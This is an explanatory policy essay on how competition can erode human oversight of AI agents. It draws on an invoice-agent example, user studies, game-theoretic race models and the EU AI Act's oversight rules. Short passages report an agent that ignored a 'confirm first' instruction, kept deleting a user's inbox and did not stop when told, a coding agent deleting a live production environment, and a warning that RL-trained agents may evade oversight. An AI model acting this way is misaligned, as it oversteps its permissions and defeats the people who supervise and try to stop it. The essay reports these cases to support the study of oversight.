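# Policy responses to the competitive erosion of human oversight of AI agents

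## What agent oversight is and how policy tries to preserve it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions through tools, accounts or other software. Human oversight of an agent is the ability of a responsible person to understand, monitor, correct and stop it. Maintaining that ability costs money, mostly in staff time, so a firm that lets it lapse can charge less than a competitor that maintains it. Proposals to prevent this kind of competition range from statutes to insurance contracts. How well any of them could work depends on what the overseer does, which varies widely even among arrangements described as "human in the loop".

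### An agent that handles invoices

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, adopts a practical definition of an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how agents are usually built. Software around a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, lets the model break a goal into smaller tasks, store and retrieve information, and call other programs. If one of those programs is a payment service for which the agent has the user's credentials, the agent can pay a bill, whereas a chatbot can only explain how to pay it.

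An imaginary distributor of kitchen equipment receives 400 supplier invoices a week. The owner buys an agent, connects it to the accounts mailbox, the purchase records and the bank, and tells it to pay valid invoices on time and query the rest. The agent can draft and send messages to suppliers, pay invoices, and delete documents it has classed as duplicates. The software company that develops and supplies the agent is the provider, and the distributor, which uses it, is the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that European law also distinguishes the company behind the underlying model. An accounts clerk at the distributor is responsible for what the agent does.

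The owner's instruction does not define a valid invoice, specify whether to query a price slightly above the order, or cover a supplier who writes that its bank details have changed. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. The clerk has to watch for errors both when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the software carries out the plan.

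### Approval, monitoring and audit

A person who approves each covered action beforehand is *in the loop*. At a checkpoint, the agent must wait until a person approves its next action. Of the controls that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) classifies, approval during the run is the only one that pauses the agent and hands the decision to a human. Checkpoints need not cover every action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which routine, reversible actions run and are logged, medium-risk actions trigger a notification, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. At the distributor, the agent might draft freely but wait for the clerk's approval before sending, paying or deleting.

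A checkpoint only works if it sits in software that the agent cannot bypass. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Telling the invoice agent to ask before paying is therefore much weaker than configuring the bank connection to refuse any payment without the clerk's approval.

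Approval can prevent any error that the reviewer recognises from what the prompt shows her. In an experiment fairly similar to the invoice case, Yan tested how many errors people recognise. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport, which few people would mind and 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%, so roughly one in three unrequested actions still went ahead, although every participant saw a plain description of each action first. The simulation touched no real accounts, which may have made participants careless,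 but a busy clerk may be careless too.

A person *on the loop* lets the agent run, monitors it and can intervene. Programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That may be right, but the company sells the product, and people interrupt for different reasons. Of the interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

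Monitoring can limit how long an agent's mistakes continue. If the invoice agent starts paying a batch of duplicates, an attentive clerk can stop the payments that have not yet left the account when she notices. She will be too late for the first payment and, with a fast agent, may be too late for the fiftieth. Gardhouse and colleagues point out two further limits. A shutdown mechanism that reacts to particular events works only if somebody foresaw those events, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which does not exist for an email that a supplier has already read.

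An audit comes too late to stop the action it examines, but it can help the firm recover money, show which permissions to withdraw, and prevent the next error of the same kind. It can also expose faults that the result hides. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The final numbers fell within the accepted tolerance, and the team discovered only by going through the steps that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Similarly, an agent at the distributor could copy the total from each invoice without ever comparing it with the order, and its record would look perfect until a supplier overcharged.

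Reading such records takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The distributor can also narrow the job before the agent starts, by capping payments or withholding the power to delete. Passi and Singh call this steering, and it means the clerk doesn't have to review actions the agent can no longer take. But somebody has to foresee the problem and commit to a rule. Yan let another 35 participants set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to a checkpoint, and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that reached them. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who reviewed each action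 individually.

### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is nominal when a review process formally exists but the reviewer lacks the information, time, skill or authority to change the outcome.

A person approving an agent's action needs enough information to judge it. A prompt that reads "Pay €4,180 to Hartmann?" gives a clerk almost nothing to go on. If the prompt adds that the account number first appeared in an email this morning, she has a reason to call and check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from the action.

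In 80 of the same file reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned off the approval prompts and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that even when people leave the prompts on, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Logged approvals are therefore weak evidence that anyone reviewed the agent's actions.

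Skill matters because many errors look fine to a layperson. Passi and Singh describe an agent moving data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. Every label shifts by a single video frame, but the code runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible. Kolt notes that people often delegate a task because they lack the skill to do it, so they also lack the skill to check it, a problem that long predates AI. An owner who bought the invoice agent to avoid hiring a bookkeeper, for example, lacks the skill to check the tax codes.

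The organization that deploys an agent decides who has authority over it. Passi and Singh want firms to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest an output before anyone relies on it. A clerk who can reject payments will rarely do so if her manager blames her for every late one. If she then approves a fraudulent payment, the approval is in her name. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in her situation, who take the blame for failures that others helped cause.

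A reviewer can have all four and still approve actions she should refuse. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company had an interest in the comparison, since it released the figures while making automated review the default on most Claude Code plans. Paid testers may also guard a test session less carefully than their own files.

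Still, 13.6% is far below the 59.6% in Yan's experiment. Yan's prompts described consequences in everyday words, and seven in 18 actions were out of bounds, while the bad command in Anthropic's test appeared only once. Rarity probably explains part of the gap, since people who have approved a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The distributor's clerk would work under the same conditions, because most invoices are genuine.

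### What oversight costs

The obvious cost of oversight is wages. Participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. At that pace the clerk could approve the distributor's 400 weekly payments in under an hour. If she instead spent three minutes on each payment, opening the invoice, comparing it with the order and checking the bank details, the job would take 20 hours a week, half of a full-time post. The distributor could truthfully describe both routines as "a person approves every payment", and an inspector who counted approvals would see no difference between them. A firm that let effective oversight become nominal in this way would save about 19 hours of wages a week. It could then cut its prices, which would give its rivals a reason to follow. This starts a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gains by lowering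 a standard that all would prefer to keep.

Waiting for human approval also delays work. An invoice that arrives on Friday evening waits for the clerk until Monday, and an early-payment discount may lapse in the meantime. The delay grows when a task has many steps. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls (single uses of an outside program) on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic attributes this partly to step-by-step approval becoming less practical as the number of steps grows.

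The customer also gives up some of the autonomy that made the agent worth buying. The distributor wanted its staff to stop handling invoices, and each checkpoint makes them handle some again. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that establishing oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's core value, and Passi and Singh say much the same about reviewing every action. Neither concludes that firms should do without oversight, but both show why a deployer might want less of it than the people its agents affect would.

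Selective review reduces all of these burdens. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, which suggests that closely reviewing a small share of actions could provide much of the oversight needed. However, Claude itself did the classifying, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. The irreversible share would be much higher in an accounts department, where most of the work is sending and paying.

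The costs also fall on different firms, since the deployer pays the clerk and the provider pays to design prompts and records she can use. Passi and Singh observe that adding a confirmation prompt is often easier than building a usable account of what an agent has done, and that the market tends to reward seamless completion over work that people can inspect. If the provider only adds the prompt, the deployer's clerk clicks through it and learns little about what the agent did.

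### Who imposes oversight and who enforces it

Policy responses differ mainly in who sets the requirement and who can punish a breach. Legislatures can write oversight into law, as the European Union did in Article 14 of its AI Act, which national authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce. Transport regulators set minimum staffing for trains and airliners and send inspectors to check; a comparable rule for agents might limit how many of them one person may supervise. In medicine, lawmakers and health regulators can require a clinician to review a system's recommendation, and licensing boards can discipline those who don't. AI developers can make commitments alone or jointly, but unless a government or a contract backs these commitments, only the signatories and public opinion can enforce them. Industry bodies write technical standards for auditors to check, and some sectors have a self-regulatory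 organization, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government regulator. Large buyers can put oversight terms into their contracts and withhold payment or sue when a supplier breaks them. Insurers can make cover conditional on similar terms, and can raise the premium or refuse the claim. Legislatures and courts can also impose liability, which applies after an agent has harmed someone. The injured person brings a claim, and a judge decides whether the provider or the deployer should have supervised the agent more closely.

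## Why competition can wear oversight down, and how a common minimum could stop it

A firm that lets careful invoice review shrink to a quick click saves wages, but that alone is no case for regulation. Firms cut costs all the time, and their customers are usually glad of it. The argument for a floor, meaning a minimum level of oversight that every competitor must meet, takes several more steps:

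1. Effective oversight costs a firm money, time or sales.
2. Customers cannot see how good the oversight is, or will not pay for it.
3. Part of the harm from poor oversight falls on outsiders, who are neither the firm nor its customers.
4. Each firm therefore gains by cutting oversight, whatever its competitors do.
5. A floor that binds every competitor removes this gain.
6. Somebody can enforce the floor.
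7. Firms cannot escape it by moving the work to a place, product or user that the rule does not reach.
8. The oversight that the floor secures reduces harm.

If all eight claims are true, a common minimum stops competition from eroding human oversight, and fewer people get hurt. The fourth claim follows from the first three only if the firms compete on price or speed, as most do.

Customers' lack of information and harm to outsiders are separate problems. Better information could help a customer who would bear the harm herself, but it does not help a supplier who goes unpaid because someone else's agent deleted a genuine invoice as a duplicate.

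The eight premises also don't show that a common minimum is worth its cost. A rule might prevent €1 million of harm a year but cost €3 million in clerks' wages. Supporters have to compare the harm prevented with the cost too, and the result will probably differ between bank transfers and draft emails.

### A game between two firms

Two hypothetical bookkeeping firms, A and B, use the same agent to pay their clients' bills. Each decides whether to keep checkpoints where a clerk compares the invoice with the order. The table gives each firm's monthly profit in thousands of euros, using invented numbers.

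| | B keeps checkpoints | B drops them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps checkpoints | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 13 |
| A drops them | A 13, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps its checkpoints, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its checkpoints, A earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. Dropping pays better in both cases, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both firms drop their checkpoints and earn 8 each, when they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. The savings have gone to clients through lower prices, and both firms now have more mistakes to correct.

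A regulator can change this by fining firms that drop their checkpoints. Once the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) exceeds 3, a firm that drops its checkpoints alone earns less than 10. A firm that drops them alongside its rival earns less than 5, when it could earn 6 by keeping them. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping its checkpoints, whatever its rival does. If inspectors detect one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed 30, which is more than two months' profit for the violator. A small firm may be unable to pay that, in which case the fine would not deter it. If the most a regulator can collect is 13, inspectors must detect more than 23% of violations.

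Weak enforcement can be worse than none for an honest firm. With an expected penalty between 2 and 3, each firm does best by doing the opposite of the other. One complies and earns 6, down from 8 before the rule, while the other cheats and earns more even after the expected penalty.

The common minimum also fails if a firm can avoid it for less than 3 a month. For example, a firm that pays 2 a month to serve its clients through a subsidiary in an unregulated country earns 11 if its rival complies.

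Nominal review works in much the same way. Suppose a firm has a clerk click quickly through its reviews, which costs 1 a month and satisfies the inspectors. The firm earns 12 while its rival pays for real checks. Raising the fine won't help, because the firm never breaks the rule as the inspectors measure it.

Real firms compete with each other every month, which makes cooperation easier. If B would respond to A cutting its checkpoints by dropping its own for good, A must compare a profit of 10 every month with 13 for one month and 8 every month after that. Keeping checkpoints is then more profitable for A as long as it values next month's profit at 60% or more of this month's, as nearly any solvent firm does. But B can only retaliate if it notices the cut, and it can't learn of the cut from A's approval log.

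### Races between AI developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply a game of this form to AI companies, which may skimp on safety work to release a system sooner. All three gave OpenAI as their affiliation. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that the other side will cooperate, a larger reward when both do, a smaller loss for a firm that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that defects alone, and a worse result when both defect.

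Trust alone won't make the bookkeepers keep their checkpoints. If A thinks B will keep its checkpoints with probability p, A expects 10p + 6(1 − p) from keeping its own and 13p + 8(1 − p) from dropping them. Dropping them is better by 2 + p, so A gains by doing so however much it trusts B, and gains slightly more as that trust grows. For A to keep its checkpoints, the payoffs have to change, and a fine would change them.

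Askell and colleagues also argue that drug companies, which profit from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure together make firms in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause. They expect those pressures to be weaker in AI, because buyers struggle to judge a complex system, harm often reaches third parties, and a large accident could cost more than a company or its insurer can pay. They also warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead countries to compete by regulating less.

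*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

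If none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where s is its safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With the same μ, two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero.

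In this version, all n teams choose the same safety level, so each still wins with probability 1/n and none has gained by cutting precautions. A common minimum that held every team at complete safety would leave their chances of winning unchanged and prevent the disaster.

More information makes the race more dangerous. When the two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%. A leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut corners, and so does a team that knows it is weak. This is an argument against publishing how far each developer has got, but not against publishing what oversight each one performs, which firms need to know to trust one another.

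The model fits invoice agents poorly because bookkeeping has no single prize and one firm's error does not ruin its competitors. Askell and colleagues concede that even among AI developers the advantage of being first may be weak, and present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. But one result does seem to apply to invoice agents. When μ is large, skill matters more than skimping on safety, and teams stay safe. Similarly, a firm whose agent misreads far fewer invoices than its rivals' agents can afford to keep a clerk to review its work. Firms that all resell the same underlying model have less to compete on besides price, so I expect them to cut back on review first.

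### Minimum quality standards

Economists have studied minimum standards mainly in markets for professional services and consumer goods. In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that quality tends to deteriorate wherever buyers know less about it than sellers do. Buyers who can't tell good from bad will only pay an average price, so the better sellers leave because they can't recover their costs. He found that a minimum standard helps in some of these markets, and that a profession setting its own standard will probably set it too high.

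Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarizes the paper, lists quality that is cheap to provide among the conditions that favor a standard. A cap on payments, which costs almost nothing, fits that condition better than a clerk's careful review, which is expensive. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that quality tends to deteriorate but found that a standard may or may not be desirable. The fact that buyers can't see quality is therefore not enough to justify a minimum standard.

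The effect of a minimum quality standard depends on how firms compete. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, analyzed an industry in which better quality takes a larger fixed investment and firms compete on price. A standard forces low-quality sellers to improve. High-quality sellers also improve to set themselves apart, but the quality gap still narrows and price competition intensifies. Prices fall relative to quality, and all buyers gain, including those who would have bought something above the standard anyway. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the fixed investment but assumed that firms compete on the quantity they sell, and found that even a mild standard reduces total welfare.

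An agent's provider looks more like one of Ronnen's sellers. After designing a prompt that shows the order beside the invoice, it can sell that prompt to another thousand customers at a posted price without redesigning it. A bookkeeping firm pays its clerk for every invoice she opens, so its review costs grow with the business, and neither result applies directly to the firm.

A floor can harm some buyers. Suppose it adds €200 a month to the price of bookkeeping. A wholesaler with hundreds of suppliers might lose more than that to errors. A café owner who knows all ten of her suppliers might lose only €30, so the floor would leave her €170 a month worse off, unless she gave up the service and paid her bills by hand. Certification would let her keep the cheaper version while the wholesaler bought the certified one, and according to Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification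 would probably do better than licensing. But the café's suppliers don't choose which version she buys. If they bear much of the harm from errors, certification doesn't protect them, and the case for a floor is stronger. Ronnen likewise finds that benefits to people other than the buyer, as with safety products, favor a standard.

### Is oversight thinning?

JumpCloud's *AI Agents Are Entering Critical Workflows. Who’s Governing Them?*, released in July 2026, reports a survey of 800 IT leaders in the United States and Britain. In the survey, 25% said that their organizations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. Over the same period, the share allowing such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells software for controlling agents, so it profits when companies worry about this. The headline of its press release, *New Study*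 (2026), says that most organizations "have abandoned" human oversight, but they are a majority only if one includes the 44% that use automated review after the fact.

The earlier figures appear to come from JumpCloud's *The Agentic IAM Pulse Report* (2026), a survey of only 261 people. That report breaks down prior approval by stage of deployment, and weighting the stages by size gives 40%. Its figure for full autonomy, 11%, also matches. If both samples were random, the true fall would be between about 8 and 22 points after allowing for sampling error, so small samples alone don't explain it.

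Changes in the survey might explain the reported decline. In its note on method, JumpCloud calls the trends "directional" because the question wording, answer options, sample and screening all differed. Every organization in the later survey used Google Workspace as its main office software. Wording can also matter a lot. The earlier report puts "human-in-the-loop approvals" at 52% of American and 64% of British organizations, presumably from a different question. Those figures differ from 40% by about as much as the reported decline.

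A comparison within the earlier survey avoids this problem. Among organizations still testing agents, 48% required approval before high-risk actions. The share was 42% among those using agents for internal or low-risk work, and 29% among those using them in business-critical work. Organizations may drop reviews as their volume of work grows, or those that trust their agents may both review less and deploy them more widely. The business-critical group contains only about 80 organizations, and JumpCloud did not track organizations from one stage to the next.

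Most other surveys measured oversight at only one point in time. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. In a survey by Zapier, which sells automation software, 55% of executives said that humans approve most actions or every action they can feasibly review. Neither survey asked specifically about high-risk actions. Unlike JumpCloud's survey, at least one survey series of large US companies found that a growing share of leaders require people to validate what agents produce. The 15-point fall JumpCloud reported is one vendor's estimate, and nobody has shown that oversight is declining across the economy.

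Low levels of oversight don't prove that oversight has eroded either. In Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* survey, about 80% of organizations lacked mature controls for agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need human approval. Many of them may never have required human approval in the first place.

There is better evidence that customers can't see the quality of oversight. People inside the firms often can't see it, and customers are unlikely to know more than they do. In JumpCloud's earlier survey, 68% of chief information officers believed their agents were fully integrated into formal access policies, compared with 35% of the IT managers and team leads closer to the work. A fifth of ISACA's respondents did not know how humans oversaw AI decisions at their organization. A survey of 505 executives by HFS Research and the technology firm Altimetrik found that 53% named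 human-in-the-loop review as their main form of AI governance, while 18% could question the reasoning behind what they approved.

None of these figures shows that competition is the cause. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026), a JumpCloud blog post, suggests that teams remove approval steps once those steps feel like a bottleneck. That is plausible, but it could happen in a firm with no rivals. Claude Code users also approve more actions automatically as they gain experience, which doesn't require competitive pressure.

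### When the market rewards oversight

A firm may keep its checkpoints because it would lose customers without them. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarizes a model by Klein and Leffler in which sellers maintain quality to protect future profits. This incentive works only if prices stay above costs, since a seller with no profits to lose has no reason to protect its reputation. Liability adds to the incentive when an injured client can trace the loss to the firm and sue.

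Buyers seem to care about control. In a survey of 603 business and technology leaders reported by Fortune (2025), 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. In JumpCloud's earlier survey, security was most often named as the main barrier to expanding the use of agents, at 26%, ahead of budgets at 13%. A provider that could demonstrate good oversight might sell more to these organizations.

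Suppose that clients in the two-firm game notice missing checkpoints and leave, so a firm that drops its checkpoints while its rival keeps them earns 9 instead of 13. Keeping checkpoints is now best if the rival keeps them, but dropping them is still best if the rival drops them. A firm will therefore keep its checkpoints if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is above two-thirds. If it thinks the chance is only one-half, an expected penalty of just over 0.5 would be enough to make it keep them, compared with 2.5 in the original game. A common minimum would still be useful, and it would be far easier to enforce. If both firms drop their checkpoints and clients would rather pay bills by hand than use either one, so that each firm earns only 5, keeping checkpoints is best whatever the rival does and no common minimum is needed.

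Competition can undermine these rewards. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that when firms compete for customers, prices can fall until the premium that made high quality worthwhile is gone. Some customers also want less oversight. EY found that 36% of consumers would prefer AI to apply discounts at checkout automatically, and 34% would let it contact customer service and fix problems without their involvement. This is reasonable for a checkout discount, since a mistake costs little and the customer bears the cost.

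Prices are one way to tell whether the market is protecting oversight. If clients can recognize oversight and value it, firms whose staff really check agents' decisions should be able to charge more without losing business. If competition is eroding oversight, those firms should lose clients to cheaper rivals and then cut their own review, even when their agents' error rates have not improved. Cuts that follow a measured fall in errors, or that are just as common in firms without close competitors, would suggest growing trust or convenience instead. Clients can also keep a careless firm in business for years if the losses from its mistakes fall on their suppliers. To separate these cases, a researcher would have to follow the same firms over time and record their prices, the minutes their clerks spend on each decision, and the errors that affect other people.

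## Laws that require human oversight

The European Union, California and Colorado have passed laws that require a person to oversee or review certain automated decisions. The first of these laws take effect in January 2027. British regulators are instead applying existing law to agents. The effect of all these measures depends partly on whether inspectors can tell effective oversight from nominal oversight.

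### Which agents the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act imposes its oversight duties only on high-risk systems. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education and the administration of justice. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system high-risk, so the rules could exclude an agent that runs for days without supervision but cover a much simpler AI system that grades exams.

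*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) matches common types of agent to the laws they trigger. A recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk under the EU AI Act. An agent that checks invoices and triggers payments has to comply with data protection law, but it is high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. A distributor that uses an agent only to check and pay invoices therefore has no duty under Article 14, the Act's main provision on oversight, to have a clerk check the payments, even though the agent's mistakes can leave suppliers unpaid.

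The invoice agent can become high-risk if its use changes, for example if the owner tells it to decide which private customers may pay in installments, which means judging their creditworthiness. Under the amended Article 25, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, a firm that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. A kitchen equipment distributor would struggle to do a software company's design work, so it would probably have to drop the idea or buy a different product.

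Many agents are general-purpose systems. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, which Gardhouse and colleagues summarize, would treat such a system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if those materials showed that high-risk uses were feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, a provider that advertised an office agent by showing it sorting job applicants could not avoid the high-risk classification by forbidding that use in the terms of service.

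### What the provider must make possible

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a recruitment agent to handle 2,000 applications for warehouse jobs. The agent ranks the applicants, interviews some of them by chat and sends rejections, and one recruiter oversees it. According to the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the agent's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the recruiter to do five things:

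- understand the agent's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden run of rejections from one town;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, so that she knows whether a score of 62 means a weak applicant or a CV that the software could not read;
- decide not to use the agent, or disregard, override or reverse its output, for example by putting a rejected applicant back on the list;
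- intervene, or interrupt the agent through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities cover most of what a reviewer needs to be effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for review. A provider could give the recruiter all five abilities, and her employer could still expect her to finish by Friday, even though she would need 100 hours to spend three minutes on each application.

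The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends rejections to job applicants itself should therefore have stronger controls than one that only ranks applicants for a recruiter. The provider is the first to judge what is proportionate, because the Act doesn't require regulators to approve a system before it is sold and requires an outside assessment only in limited circumstances. A provider whose competitors sell agents with lighter controls has a reason to conclude that lighter controls are enough.

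Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If two people each catch 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, 16% get past both, compared with 40% if the second person just trusts the first. An inspector can easily check that a record has two names on it, but would need to know what the second person saw to tell whether the checks were separate.

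The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would be most serious.

### What the deployer must do

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. A supermarket that uses a system to produce rankings, for example, could not give the job to a temp with no training or power to change a ranking. Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system and suspend its use when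 risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise.

The Act requires the provider to specify oversight measures, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it does not clearly oblige the deployer to implement them. In their view, the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions for use does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. That may be too pessimistic. If the instructions tell the supermarket to have a recruiter open every rejected application, and she opens none, the supermarket is hardly following them. But a provider that wants to sell its agent has little reason to write such a demanding instruction.

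The supermarket, as the deployer, pays the recruiter, so competition gives it a reason to cut her hours. A strict rule on the design of the stop button does not prevent the supermarket from cutting 90 of her 100 hours.

An inspector could press the stop button, read the training records, and check whether the recruiter had ever put a rejected applicant back on the list. These checks would show whether effective oversight was possible, but not whether it took place. Time records would help, since a recruiter is unlikely to have properly reviewed 2,000 decisions in one afternoon. The rate at which the recruiter overrules the agent is harder to interpret, because overruling it once in 2,000 cases could mean either that the agent is very accurate or that she isn't checking its decisions.

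The inspector could tell these explanations apart by planting 20 obviously wrong rejections among the real ones and counting how many the recruiter caught. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands worked roughly this way. Article 14 does not prescribe such a test, but a regulator has some basis for asking for one because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively".

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

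These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the recruitment agent, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product legislation. Gardhouse and colleagues say slow progress on technical standards was a key reason for the delay.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Providers that follow a harmonized standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognized, are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, so this standard could decide what Article 14 means in practice. According to Nannini and colleagues, it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The standards bodies were aiming to finish the set of standards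 by the end of 2026, and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favorable enquiry vote.

A standard could give inspectors the measure that Article 14 lacks. It might require providers to record how long reviewers spend on each case, or deployers to run tests with planted errors. But it may be less specific. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the accuracy standard offers general metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. If the oversight standard follows the same pattern, providers will know which aspects of oversight to document, but inspectors will still not know how much oversight is enough.

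### Stopping an agent in a safe state

Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the stop-button requirement treats halting an agent as straightforward. They point to Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which by their account deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping an agent after such a deletion does not restore a safe state. The objection is weaker for the supermarket's recruitment agent, because if the recruiter pauses it, any remaining rejections are not sent.

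They also complain that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when people need technical help such as anomaly detection and automated logging to control an agent. This description is fair to Article 14 but less fair to the Act as a whole, since Article 12 deals with logging and prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight together.

The provider may also lack the information it needs to comply, because most agents run on a model that another company developed. The provider has to understand how that model behaves to help the recruiter interpret a ranking, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to make this possible.

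Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the Act's design, arguing that its definition of an AI system fits agents well and that its rules already address agents' risks in principle. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. For example, a recruitment agent that remembers a recruiter's past choices might start ranking applicants according to one of her habits, which neither she nor the provider has noticed. They also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for reaching a goal, may evade oversight.

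The paper advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inspector could compare this inventory with the agent's permissions fairly quickly, and might find, for instance, that an agent described as drafting rejections can also send them.

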